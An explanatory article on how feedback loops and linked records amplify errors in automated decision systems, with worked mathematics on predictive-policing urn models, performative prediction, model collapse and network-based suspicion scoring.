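# Feedback loops and the spread of errors through networks in AI-driven decision systems

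## What feedback loops, relational networks and decision architectures are

Police forces, hospitals, welfare agencies, banks and online platforms use software to help decide where to patrol, which patients to prioritize, whose benefits to investigate and whose accounts to close. A decision system is software, with or without human reviewers, whose outputs decide or help decide what happens to people, places or records. Many such systems use machine learning, a family of methods that find statistical patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones.

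Two mechanisms can turn a small mistake in a decision system into a large one. A feedback loop is a path by which a system's output changes its own later input, so an error may later be mistaken for new evidence. Error propagation is the spread of an error from one person, record or piece of software to others connected to it. Both occur within the decision architecture, which consists of all the models, data sources, thresholds, human reviewers and appeals that produce a decision, and the connections among them. A model that does little harm where a caseworker reads every flag may do much more where a flag stops a payment overnight.

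### One decision, from data to retraining

An imaginary welfare agency that looks for fraud keeps a file on each claim, with income, address, household size and past payments. The facts used in the calculation are called features. The agency also has old claims that investigators have already settled, each with a recorded answer, fraud or no fraud, called the label. The software fits a model to the old claims, then gives each new claim a score from 0 to 100 before anyone knows whether the claim is honest. A threshold turns the score into an action. In this case, the software flags every claim that scores 70 or more. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes this sequence of features, prediction and threshold as the basic structure of most automated decisions about people, from loans to job interviews.

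A caseworker reads each flagged claim and either drops the matter or sends it to an investigator. The agency may suspend payment in the meantime, and the claimant may appeal.

Suppose the system receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 500 claims, including 120 of the fraudulent ones. The other 380 flagged claims are false positives, and the 80 fraudulent claims that scored too low to be flagged are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the system wrongly flags, here 380 out of 9,800, or just under 4%. Even at this rate, about three in four flagged claims are honest, because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones.

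If the caseworkers pass on every flag, investigators examine 500 claims and record their findings. The agency adds these findings to its files and occasionally fits the model again on the larger dataset, which is called retraining. The new labels are system-generated data, meaning that they exist, or have the values they have, because of the system's earlier decisions. The 80 missed frauds have no finding or, worse, are recorded as honest claims. If the agency had also investigated 200 randomly chosen claims, it would have some outside data, meaning data it would have recorded in the same way whatever the system decided.

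A label can also be wrong even when it matches the files, so checking it against them will not reveal the error. Baumann and co-authors simulated 100,000 loan applicants at a bank whose clerks forgave men's late repayments more readily than women's, so the repayment records understated women's creditworthiness. The more they biased the records against women, the less accurately the model predicted true creditworthiness. They could measure this because they had generated the true values. A real bank has only its records, so it could judge an unfair and inaccurate model to be fair and accurate.

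### Five places where a decision can re-enter

The imaginary agency's decisions feed back through its training data, but decisions can also feed back in other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) represents the path from data to decision as an engineer's block diagram and identifies five loops, based on which blocks the final decision can alter.

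| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system next time | Voice assistants work badly for non-native speakers, who stop using them, so new training data come mainly from native speakers |
| Individual | The people themselves | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about people | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it |
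| Outcome | What happens, before anyone records it | A lender charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default likelier |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Police record crime in the districts where a forecast sends them, and not elsewhere |

The published version, which Baumann reprints, tests the scheme against 27 papers on feedback. Every example in them fits, so the scheme is complete for the literature reviewed. According to the paper, splitting the blocks more finely could produce more loops.

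Several loops can run in one system at once, and lending can have all five. People may also respond strategically. For example, an applicant may open extra credit lines to improve a score, which changes the features without making the applicant better able to repay.

Model loops and outcome loops differ in how they can be repaired. In a model loop, evidence is missing, and the welfare agency can recover some of it by investigating claims at random. In an outcome loop, the decision has altered the evidence. In the reprinted version's medical example, doctors give a critically ill patient palliative care after a model predicts the patient will die. The patient dies, and the record appears to confirm a prediction that may have been wrong. Auditing the files cannot show what would have happened under curative treatment. Contamination bias is the distortion that arises when a hospital or other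 user retrains a model on outcomes that the model's alerts have changed.

Not every loop makes errors grow. Engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a disturbance and negative when it damps one, whether or not the result is welcome. How fast an error grows or fades depends on the loop gain, the share of an error that returns as new error after one round. Pagan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the labels, since a positive loop can level off when part of the system reaches its limit, and a negative one can still swing out of control.

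They also simulated a recommendation platform with 1,000 users in two groups, switching on one loop at a time. With a feature loop, the platform's records initially understated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new click or non-click corrected the record a little, and after 50,000 steps the bias was gone. A sampling loop instead widened the gap in size between the groups. Users who received no recommendation left, newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger, and one group shrank from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps. The feature loop's correction depends on the assumption that new clicks measure interest accurately. Where new records carry the old bias, as arrest records might, there is no reason to expect the same correction.

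### Two kinds of network

Errors also spread from one case to another through relational networks. A relational network is a set of people, accounts or records (the nodes) joined by links such as a shared address, a payment or a joint arrest. One tool that relies on such links is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the course notes *Bias and fairness in machine learning*, its estimates are based partly on arrests among the defendant's friends and family as well as the defendant's own.

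The other network links the components that make decisions: databases, models, reviewers and offices that pass their outputs to one another. One error can spread through both networks. Suppose an investigator at the welfare agency wrongly records fraud against Anna. Ben rents a room at the same address, and the model treats a fraud finding at a claimant's address as a warning sign. His score rises from 60 to 75, and the agency suspends his payments too. The agency also sends its file on Anna to the city housing office, where a separate program moves her down the waiting list. The error has reached Ben through a link between two people and the housing office through a link between two components. If Anna then falls behind with her rent, and the agency's model counts arrears as a sign of fraud, the error has also created a feedback loop.

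Anna's false record has directly caused two further wrong decisions. The average number of further wrong decisions that each wrong decision directly causes is called the reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. A chain in which each wrong decision helps to cause the next is called a cascade. Each route by which an error spreads needs its own fix. Removing shared addresses from the model would protect Ben but would not affect the waiting list. Correcting Anna's file would help at the housing office only if the correction reached it.

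*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. The paper also describes how an unannounced improvement to one model can make a downstream model worse, because the downstream model has learned from the faulty output and adjusted to the fault.

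More recent systems have more components for an error to pass through. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware up to software agents that plan and act. They trace how an error in the data can pass into a model, then an application, and then the coordination of several agents. Their framework is a checklist for finding weak points and does not measure how often errors spread between layers.

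### Where the concern comes from

Engineers built useful feedback into machines long before it became a concern in software. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the setting and acts to reduce the difference. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried during the Second World War to build a device that would predict the path of enemy aircraft. The device was unsuccessful, but they worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn its central idea into a general account of purposeful behaviour in machines, animals and people.

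In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained feedback as using the difference between intended and actual motion as a new input. He also described how feedback can make a ship's steering engine fail. If the engine corrects too sharply after a delay, the rudder overshoots, and each later correction overshoots further the other way until the mechanism swings wildly and breaks down. The engine's feedback does at least come from the actual position of the tiller, whereas the welfare agency judges its model by findings from cases the model itself flagged.

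The worry about connected failures also comes from the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow analysed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published a general theory in 1984. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures that the plant could easily have handled individually. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

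Perrow blamed two properties of the system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and Perrow lists feedback loops among the signs of complexity. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government patient-safety site's summary of Perrow's book, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain time once it has started, and names hospitals as the only type of health care organisation that fits this description.

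Perrow's chart of industries groups welfare agencies with universities, as complex but loosely coupled. Clerks could wait, ask again or reverse a decision. Software that suspends a payment the moment a score reaches 70 removes some of that slack, so automating may move an agency towards the chart's corner for complex, tightly coupled systems, where nuclear plants sit. Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, a magazine essay, notes that the chart omitted AI and would place it beside nuclear plants and space missions. This is an analogy, and Perrow's own account gives some reason for caution, since he wrote that accidents from interacting failures are rare and that failures of a single component are vastly more frequent. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, puts more faith in training and learning from experience.

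Concern about feedback loops entered machine learning as a maintenance problem. Sculley and colleagues distinguished direct loops, in which a model influences which data it is later trained on, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. They imagined stock-market models at two unconnected investment companies. A bug in one model changes what that company buys, and those purchases may change what the other company's model does. Neither company would find the loop by inspecting its own software. Loops are even harder to notice when they act slowly, as when a team seldom updates its model. For direct loops, the engineers suggested adding some randomness to the system's choices or shielding part of the data from the model's influence, which amounts to collecting data from outside the loop. They wrote from experience with live systems and did not estimate how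 common either kind of loop is.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof shows that a result holds whenever its assumptions do. For example, it might show that a certain retraining rule will concentrate patrols in one of two districts that have equal crime. Finding out whether any police force follows such a rule requires access to the force.

Simulations lack that generality but can include more detail. Researchers can run one loop in isolation for thousands of rounds, which a real city would not permit, and see where their assumptions lead. Pagan and colleagues complain that much of the simulation work on long-run effects uses ad hoc models, which makes the studies hard to compare. Starting from real police or hospital records helps only with the first round, because researchers still have to invent the rules for how people and institutions respond.

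A randomised experiment gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect. If researchers randomly choose which participants see an earlier decision, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is the effect of seeing it. It remains uncertain how far the result from a short task applies to a working office, with its deadlines, habits and consequences for mistakes.

Field studies measure systems in actual use, so they can show whether an effect is large enough to matter in a given place. Comparisons are difficult, though, because districts with heavy patrols differ from other districts in many ways, and the crime records may themselves be system-generated data. A field study deserves more trust if it has outside data, such as a survey that asks residents about crime whether or not police patrolled their street.

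Case reports, including official inquiries and press investigations, can establish that a failure happened and trace it step by step, often in more detail than any other method allows. However, they cannot show how often such failures happen. As Perrow explained, investigators who find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants that had both and ran without trouble. An inquiry into one welfare agency's wrongful debts has the same gap until someone examines the agencies that bought similar software and had no scandal.

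## The mathematics of errors amplified by feedback loops

Whether an error in a feedback loop fades, levels off or grows without limit depends on the loop gain, g. Suppose a fault in the welfare agency's records makes its model overstate lodgers' fraud risk by an extra 2 points each time staff retrain it. Investigators then check lodgers more closely and find more fraud, so the new labels also carry a share g of the existing overstatement into the retrained model. If e is the error added each round (here 2 points), the overstatement is e after one round, e + ge after two, and e + ge + g²e after three. When g is below 1, each term is smaller than the one before, and the total tends to e/(1 − g).

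A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the error, from 2 points to 4, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, to 20. Small differences in gain matter most near 1, where raising the gain from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final error. High-gain loops also take longer to reach their final error, which makes them easy to miss. After four rounds, a loop with a gain of 0.5 has reached 94% of its final error. A loop with a gain of 0.9 has reached only 34% and needs 22 rounds to get to 90%.

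At a gain of 1, the error grows by e every round. Above 1, it grows faster each round until it reaches a limit, such as a risk score's maximum of 100 or the total number of patrols that can be sent to a district. With a negative gain, the error returns with the opposite sign, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicted a jam there. A gain of −0.5 shrinks the error to two-thirds of e. Below −1, the swings widen each time, as in the steering engine that Wiener described.

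Data from outside the loop lower its gain. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, showed this for a photo-tagging model whose owner retrains it on pictures from the web. In each round, people label m new pictures and accept the model's labels on k others. If each newly trained model adds at most δ to the bias already in its training data, the total bias stays below δ × (m + k)/m. This is the loop-gain formula with g = k/(m + k), the model's share of the new labels. The bound is 2δ if half the new labels come from the model and 10δ if nine in ten do.

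The size of the error in each round depends partly on how a model turns probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers in which nothing visible separates doctors from nurses, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label tags every new picture as a nurse, so the imbalance grows. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time leaves the balance unchanged but mislabels more pictures. Their result also assumes that the model doesn't influence which photographs people take. Police forecasts influence where officers look, so they need a different mathematical model.

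### Patrols drawn from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the policing loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Red balls represent recorded crimes in A, and black balls those in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Nobody records anything in the other area, so all the new data come from the area the draw selected. The goal is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime.

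Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The urn changes only on days when the officer finds a crime, so we can ignore the others. The first new ball is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next new ball is red with probability 2/3. The first two new balls are therefore both red with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. They are both black with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Similarly, after 100 new balls, every number of red ones from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Area A's long-run share of patrols could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime.

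With other starting counts, the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation to understand this random limit. Economists rediscovered the effect and named it "lock-in".

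Starting with more recorded incidents makes the outcome less random but no more accurate. Ensign and colleagues used data from two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If two areas with equal crime started from those counts, the first area's long-run share would follow a Beta distribution with a mean of about 62% and a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points. On average, the share of red balls after each draw equals the share before it, so an initial error carries over in full, which means the loop gain is 1. The share settles down because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the urn's contents, but nothing moves it towards the correct value.

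Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The correct share of patrols for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. Even if 47.6% of the balls are red, the share will not stay there. The officer visits A less often than B and also finds crime there less often per visit, so the difference in crime counts twice and only 45.2% of new balls are red.

At every stage, the ratio of red to black among the new balls is, on average, 10/11 of the ratio already in the urn. The two ratios can be equal only if one colour has disappeared. When the urn is nearly all red, the share of black balls tends to grow, so the only stable state is all black. Ensign and colleagues use a general theorem about two-colour urns to prove that, with probability 1, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%, even though the crime rates differ by only one point.

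### Adding crimes that residents report

Police files also contain crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer was nearby. If patrols don't affect the rate at which people report crimes, these reports are data from outside the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues give patrol discoveries a weight w and residents' reports a weight 1 − w. Each day, residents of both areas file reports in proportion to the amount of crime in their area, and the officer adds any crimes found in the area visited.

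In the long run, new balls must arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in the urn. If A receives a share x of the patrols, its expected addition is 0.10 × (wx + 1 − w), and B's is 0.11 × (w(1 − x) + 1 − w). Setting A's part of the total equal to x gives a quadratic equation. Its stable solution is the long-run share x∗:

x∗ = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − cκ]

In this formula, c is the correct share, 10/21, and κ (kappa) measures the influence of the reports relative to that of the loop. κ is the total weighted rate of reports, (1 − w) × 0.21, divided by the weighted gap in discoveries, w × 0.01. At equal weights κ is 21, so x∗ = 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%.

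| Weight on patrol discoveries | κ | Area A's long-run share of patrols (correct share: 47.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 46.4% |
| 90% | 2.33 | 37.6% |
| 99% | 0.21 | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The error in the top row is small because the loop gain is low. If the whole urn were refilled at the correct patrol shares, the double counting would lower A's share by 0.8 points. About a third of any existing error would return at each refill, so the formula e/(1 − g) gives a total error of 0.8/(1 − 1/3) = 1.2 points, which lowers A's share from 47.6% to 46.4%. At a weight of 99%, the gain is about 0.98 and the error grows too large for this simple calculation, so the full formula is needed.

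A later passage of the paper approximates the formula as cκ/(κ + 1). At a weight of 90%, this gives 33.3% instead of the full formula's 37.6%. Under both formulas, reports weaken the runaway feedback but don't remove the error. The error also grows with the gap between the areas' crime rates. At equal weights and crime rates of 10% and 20%, A should receive 33.3% of patrols but gets 26.8%. Ensign and colleagues point out that forecasts are most useful to a police force when crime rates differ, which is also when the distortion is worst.

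### Correcting for where the officer went

Dividing each discovery by the probability of the visit that produced it corrects the double counting. If the officer visits A with probability p on a given day, the expected discoveries are p × 0.10 in A and (1 − p) × 0.11 in B. The division cancels p and 1 − p, leaving the true rates of 0.10 and 0.11 whatever the pattern of patrols. Survey statisticians use the same weighting, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample.

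Ensign and colleagues reach the same ratio by discarding records. If A receives 90% of patrols, they keep one in ten of the crimes found there and nine in ten of those found in B. The expected additions are then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.10 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.11 for B, a ratio of 10 to 11, so A's share of the urn moves towards 47.6% from any starting point. The filter works on the data before they reach the forecasting software, so a police force could use it without access to the program's code. The team also tried it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program.

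The repair loses information because the filter, at a 90:10 split, throws away more than four-fifths of the discoveries. Weighting keeps them all, but a single crime in an area with a 1% chance of a visit counts a hundred times, which makes the estimates unstable. Neither method works if an area's chance of a visit falls to zero, because there are no discoveries there to filter or reweight.

When the data include residents' reports, filtering only the discoveries is enough, because discoveries and reports then both arrive in the ratio 10 to 11. The published method also gives full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. That step alone would be enough. Doing both overcorrects slightly, and at equal weights A would settle near 48.1%.

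### When retraining settles down

The urn describes a model loop, in which decisions determine what officers see. In an outcome loop, such as the lender's, predictions also change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of both effects. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is about. In this framework, every possible model has its own data distribution, the one that would arise if the institution used that model. Each retraining uses only the data that the current model produced.

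Three quantities determine whether this process settles. The first is the sensitivity, ε (epsilon), which measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one into the other.

The other two describe the loss function, the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to minimise. The smoothness, β (beta), limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity, γ (gamma), is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is pictured as a bowl with the best model at the bottom, a large γ means a steep bowl whose lowest point is hard to shift.

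Suppose two models differ by a distance d. Their data then differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd and moves the point where the loss is lowest by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ, which acts as a loop gain. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes at most seven rounds if the factor is 0.5, but may take 44 if it is 0.9.

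Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. In one example, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the next forecast is 1. That produces an outcome of 0, and the forecasts keep alternating forever. Meeting the conditions guarantees that retraining settles down, but a particular system may still do so when ε is larger than γ/β.

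### Stable and still wrong

A model is performatively stable when retraining no longer changes it, because it is already the best fit to the data it helps to produce. It may still be wrong about what would happen without it. Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds 0.2 points of actual risk through higher interest. The bank forecasts 8% and sees 9.6% default. It retrains, forecasts 9.6% and sees 9.92%. With further retraining, the forecasts converge to 8/(1 − 0.2), or 10%, where forecast and outcome agree. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the bank's records would then find no error, even though a fifth of the defaults result from the higher interest that the forecasts caused.

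Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same form, a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast has no effect, and the stable forecast is 62.5%. The forecast with the smallest average error is higher, at 66.7%, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Pushing the coin further from 50% makes it easier to predict, which reduces the average error by more than overshooting adds to it. A bank that minimised prediction error alone could likewise reduce that error by making its customers' outcomes more certain.

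Retraining can also converge to the worst model available. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which, for one choice of constants, each round multiplies the model's single parameter θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks toward zero. The institution's actual loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Each step looks like an improvement because retraining treats the latest data as fixed, but the data change again once the new model is in use. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose opinions sound right only among people who already share them.

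*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a class of models that harm a group of patients but remain good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, because the harmed patients' worse outcomes fit the predictions. The earlier example of palliative care shows this pattern. The paper also considers calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates. It proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has changed nothing. This result counts against the common hospital practice of treating steady calibration as a sign of success.

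### When feedback is strong

The 2020 theorem covers weak feedback, where εβ/γ is below 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. Computer scientists know no efficient method for that problem and doubt that one exists. The result holds even for a simple squared-error loss and data that shift linearly with the model. It concerns the hardest cases, so the problem may still be easy to solve for a given bank or hospital.

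Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the obstacle by using a random mix of models instead of a single one. The institution retrains on all the data collected so far, keeps each version, and picks one at random for each decision. For the loss functions they cover, no fixed model would have predicted the resulting data noticeably better on average than this random mix, and any gap shrinks with more rounds of retraining. In the alternating example, the retrained forecasts cluster near one half.

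Their proof needs no assumption about how people respond, which matters because many real decisions use thresholds. Public schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the graduation rate jumps there. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the threshold and greatly change the outcome, so the 2020 theorem's limit on sensitivity does not hold. A drawback of random choice is that two identical students may face different models.

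Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. On a video platform, viewing time might depend partly on a video's quality, which is the stable signal, and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. Without further measures, predictions settle at the signal divided by 1 − g if g is between −1 and 1, as in the loan example. If the feedback is stronger, a penalty on large predictions can bring the effective gain below 1. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also works for positive feedback of any strength. If clicks depend 90% on display and 10% on quality, the ranking still converges to quality, though slowly.

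Hardt's result preserves only the ranking of items, and the absolute numbers remain inflated or shrunken. The ranking holds only if the feedback is about equally strong for every item. Suppose a documentary would hold viewers for 10 minutes on merit and a game show for 9, with feedback gains of 0.1 and 0.5. The predictions settle at 11.1 minutes for the documentary and 18 for the game show, which reverses their order. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that penalties can remove the meaningful solutions along with the instability.

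Hardt's optimism is compatible with the runaway urn model. When the police file contains only crimes that patrols discover, it shows no crime in areas they don't visit, so none of the data is independent of the patrols. Residents' reports supply the missing stable signal, so even a 1% weight on them keeps A's share above zero.

### Models trained on their own output

Generative models, which produce text or images, enter a similar loop when later models train on their output, and researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Whether it happens depends largely on what happens to the original data. For linear models, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that error grows without limit if each round's output replaces the old data, but stays below a fixed ceiling if the output is added to it. Hardt proves that with unlimited data and 10% fresh human data in every round, each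 round multiplies an initial error by 0.9, so the error fades away. *Position* (2025), a paper on what model collapse means, points out that a constant share of fresh data is sufficient but not necessary. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these results by finding that models degrade unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to nothing. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reserves the term for error that grows without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model with one trained on real data alone. A loop with a gain of 0.9 that adds a small new error each round collapses only by the second definition, because its error levels off at ten times the amount added per round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds this kind of drift in diffusion models, a common type of image generator, even with a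 fixed share of fresh data. The damage can be modest. In the simpler task of estimating a bell curve, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that the error at most doubles, and that it later falls again unless every new batch is entirely synthetic.

### What the proofs assume

Many of these theorems describe a limit after infinitely many rounds, which may be far from anything a police force or bank will see. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) gives the rate at which such urns approach their limits. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, A's share of patrols eventually falls in proportion to n^(−1/11), where n is the number of patrols, so halving the share takes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as many patrols. If one officer patrols once a day, the share reached after three years would take more than 5,000 years to halve. With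 the drug-use rates Ensign and colleagues used for their two Oakland districts, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, halving takes only about 19 times as many patrols.

Discarding old data makes the runaway faster, because it keeps the urn small and gives each new ball more influence. When Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, their simulated patrols converged on a single Oakland district within 1,000 days. Real forecasting programs often train only on recent data, so they may resemble this version more than one that keeps all its data.

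A feedback loop can also correct itself too slowly to matter in practice. Pemantle describes an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour after each draw. The share of red tends to exactly one half, so even one ball of the opposite colour per draw is enough to prevent permanent lock-in. But after n draws the distance from one half has shrunk only roughly as n^(−0.002), and no real process would last long enough to halve it.

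The urn proof also assumes that officers discover crime and residents report it at the true rate in each area. If both areas had equal crime but officers recorded 10% more of it per visit in B, the corrected urn would converge to 47.6% for A instead of the correct 50%. The correction removes the effect of unequal visits but not any bias in what officers record. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might not work without this assumption. Crime rates in the urn also never respond to patrols. If patrols deter crime, visits to an area reduce what later officers find there, which would lower the loop gain. Field evidence such as the Los Angeles trial is needed to determine whether this happens and how strongly.

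The theory of performative prediction makes fewer claims about policing, but applying it requires numbers that institutions rarely have, and nobody can determine ε by inspecting a bank's software. The 2020 theorem also assumes that the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever the institution uses it. Hardt offers a way to measure the gain in the simplest case. If one retraining raises a prediction by 8 points and the next raises it by 6, the gain is 6/8, or 0.75, and the prediction will rise by 32 points in total if the process continues. The calculation fails if the economy or customers' behaviour changes between the two rounds, because the second change in the prediction then includes outside effects as well as feedback.

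Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that the more a system's predictions influence people, the harder it is for the system to learn how they respond. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A lender's forecasts could then be right for every existing customer but wrong for new applicants.

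## The mathematics of errors that spread through linked records

How far an error travels through a relational network depends on how many links each person has and how much suspicion each link passes on. Some links may also be wrong, and these carry the error to people who have no connection with its source.

### False links

Even an accurate method of detecting links can produce a network full of false ones, because most pairs of people have no connection. In *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, Newman (2017) worked this out for 96 American university students, using phone records of when they were near one another on eight consecutive Wednesdays in 2005. He counted a link for each day on which two students' phones came close. Being near someone is weak evidence of knowing them, because strangers also pass in the street.

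No record showed who really knew whom, so Newman estimated the error rates from the pattern of repeated sightings. About p = 3.35% of pairs had a real connection. On any one day, the phones detected a real connection with probability t = 42.42% and produced a false link between two unconnected students with probability f = 0.43%. The share of observed links that are false is then

(1 − p)f / [pt + (1 − p)f]

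which comes to about 23%. The 96 students form 4,560 pairs, of which about 153 have a real connection. On a typical Wednesday the phones detect 65 of these and also link 19 of the other 4,407 pairs, so 19 of the 84 observed links are false. The same arithmetic explains why three in four of the imaginary welfare agency's flagged claims were honest.

Whether more data helps depends on how an analyst uses it. Under Newman's fitted rates, accepting every pair seen together at least once in the eight days would capture nearly all the real connections but also about 149 false ones, so half the links in the network would be false. Requiring at least two sightings would keep 92% of the real connections and include only about two false ones. A pair seen together once has about a 7% chance of being connected, and a pair seen twice has a 93% chance.

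This improvement depends on the model's assumption that errors on different days are independent. Two strangers who catch the same bus every Wednesday would appear together repeatedly. Similarly, a second record of a shared address in a welfare database may be a copy of the first.

Asking people directly doesn't remove the problem. Newman also analysed a survey in which students at a small American high school named their friends. The estimated chance of reporting a friendship that didn't exist was only about 1% per pair, but about one in three reported friendships was false.

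A stricter test for links lets in fewer false ones but misses more real ones. In *Improving Network Inference*, Cecchini, Thiel and colleagues (2018) simulated this trade-off for researchers who map connections in the brain, who often accept a 5% chance of declaring a link where none exists. For networks of 100 nodes, the error rate that best reproduced the average number of links per node was 3% when links formed at random, 1.2% when a few nodes had a large share of them, and 0.7% for "small-world" networks, in which most links are local and a few are long-range. With 250 nodes, the best rate for small-world networks fell to 0.4%, because the number of unconnected pairs increases much faster than the number of real links as a network grows.

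These rates work because false links offset missed ones. At 0.7%, the small-world network has about the right number of links, but roughly one in six is false. An accurate total may be enough for describing a brain, but it does little for a claimant whom the software has linked to the wrong household.

### Guilt by association as an algorithm

Fraud and security software often raises the score of a person or record because of what they are linked to. In *An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis*, Šubelj, Furlan and Bajec (2011) describe a prototype that spreads suspicion scores through networks of drivers, passengers, vehicles and collisions. They consider fully automatic fraud detection impossible in practice and leave the final judgement to an investigator. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes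 TITAN, a Microsoft system that scores files, email addresses and internet addresses for hundreds of thousands of organisations. Automatic defences use these scores and can, for example, disable a user's account.

In a basic version of this method, each node's score is its own evidence plus a fraction α of a weighted average of its neighbours' scores. If b lists the nodes' own evidence, s lists their final scores and the matrix W holds the weights, then s = b + αWs. Solving for s gives

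s = (I − αW)⁻¹b = b + αWb + α²W²b + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of scores unchanged. The first term of the sum is the original evidence, the second is what reaches direct neighbours, and the third is what has travelled along two links.

Suppose Anna, Ben and a third lodger, Carla, share an address, and each is linked to the other two. An investigator's mistake adds 10 points to Anna's score. With α = 0.8 and equal weights, each person passes 40% of any new points to each of the other two.

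| Round | Added to Anna | Added to Ben | Added to Carla | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 5.12 |
| All rounds | 21.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 50 |

Each round adds 80% as much error as the one before, so the total is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points, or five times the original error. A feedback loop with a gain of 0.8 gives the same sum. The formula holds for a network of any size if the weights are balanced, meaning that the shares each node passes to its neighbours add up to α. Raising α to 0.9 would double the total to 100 points.

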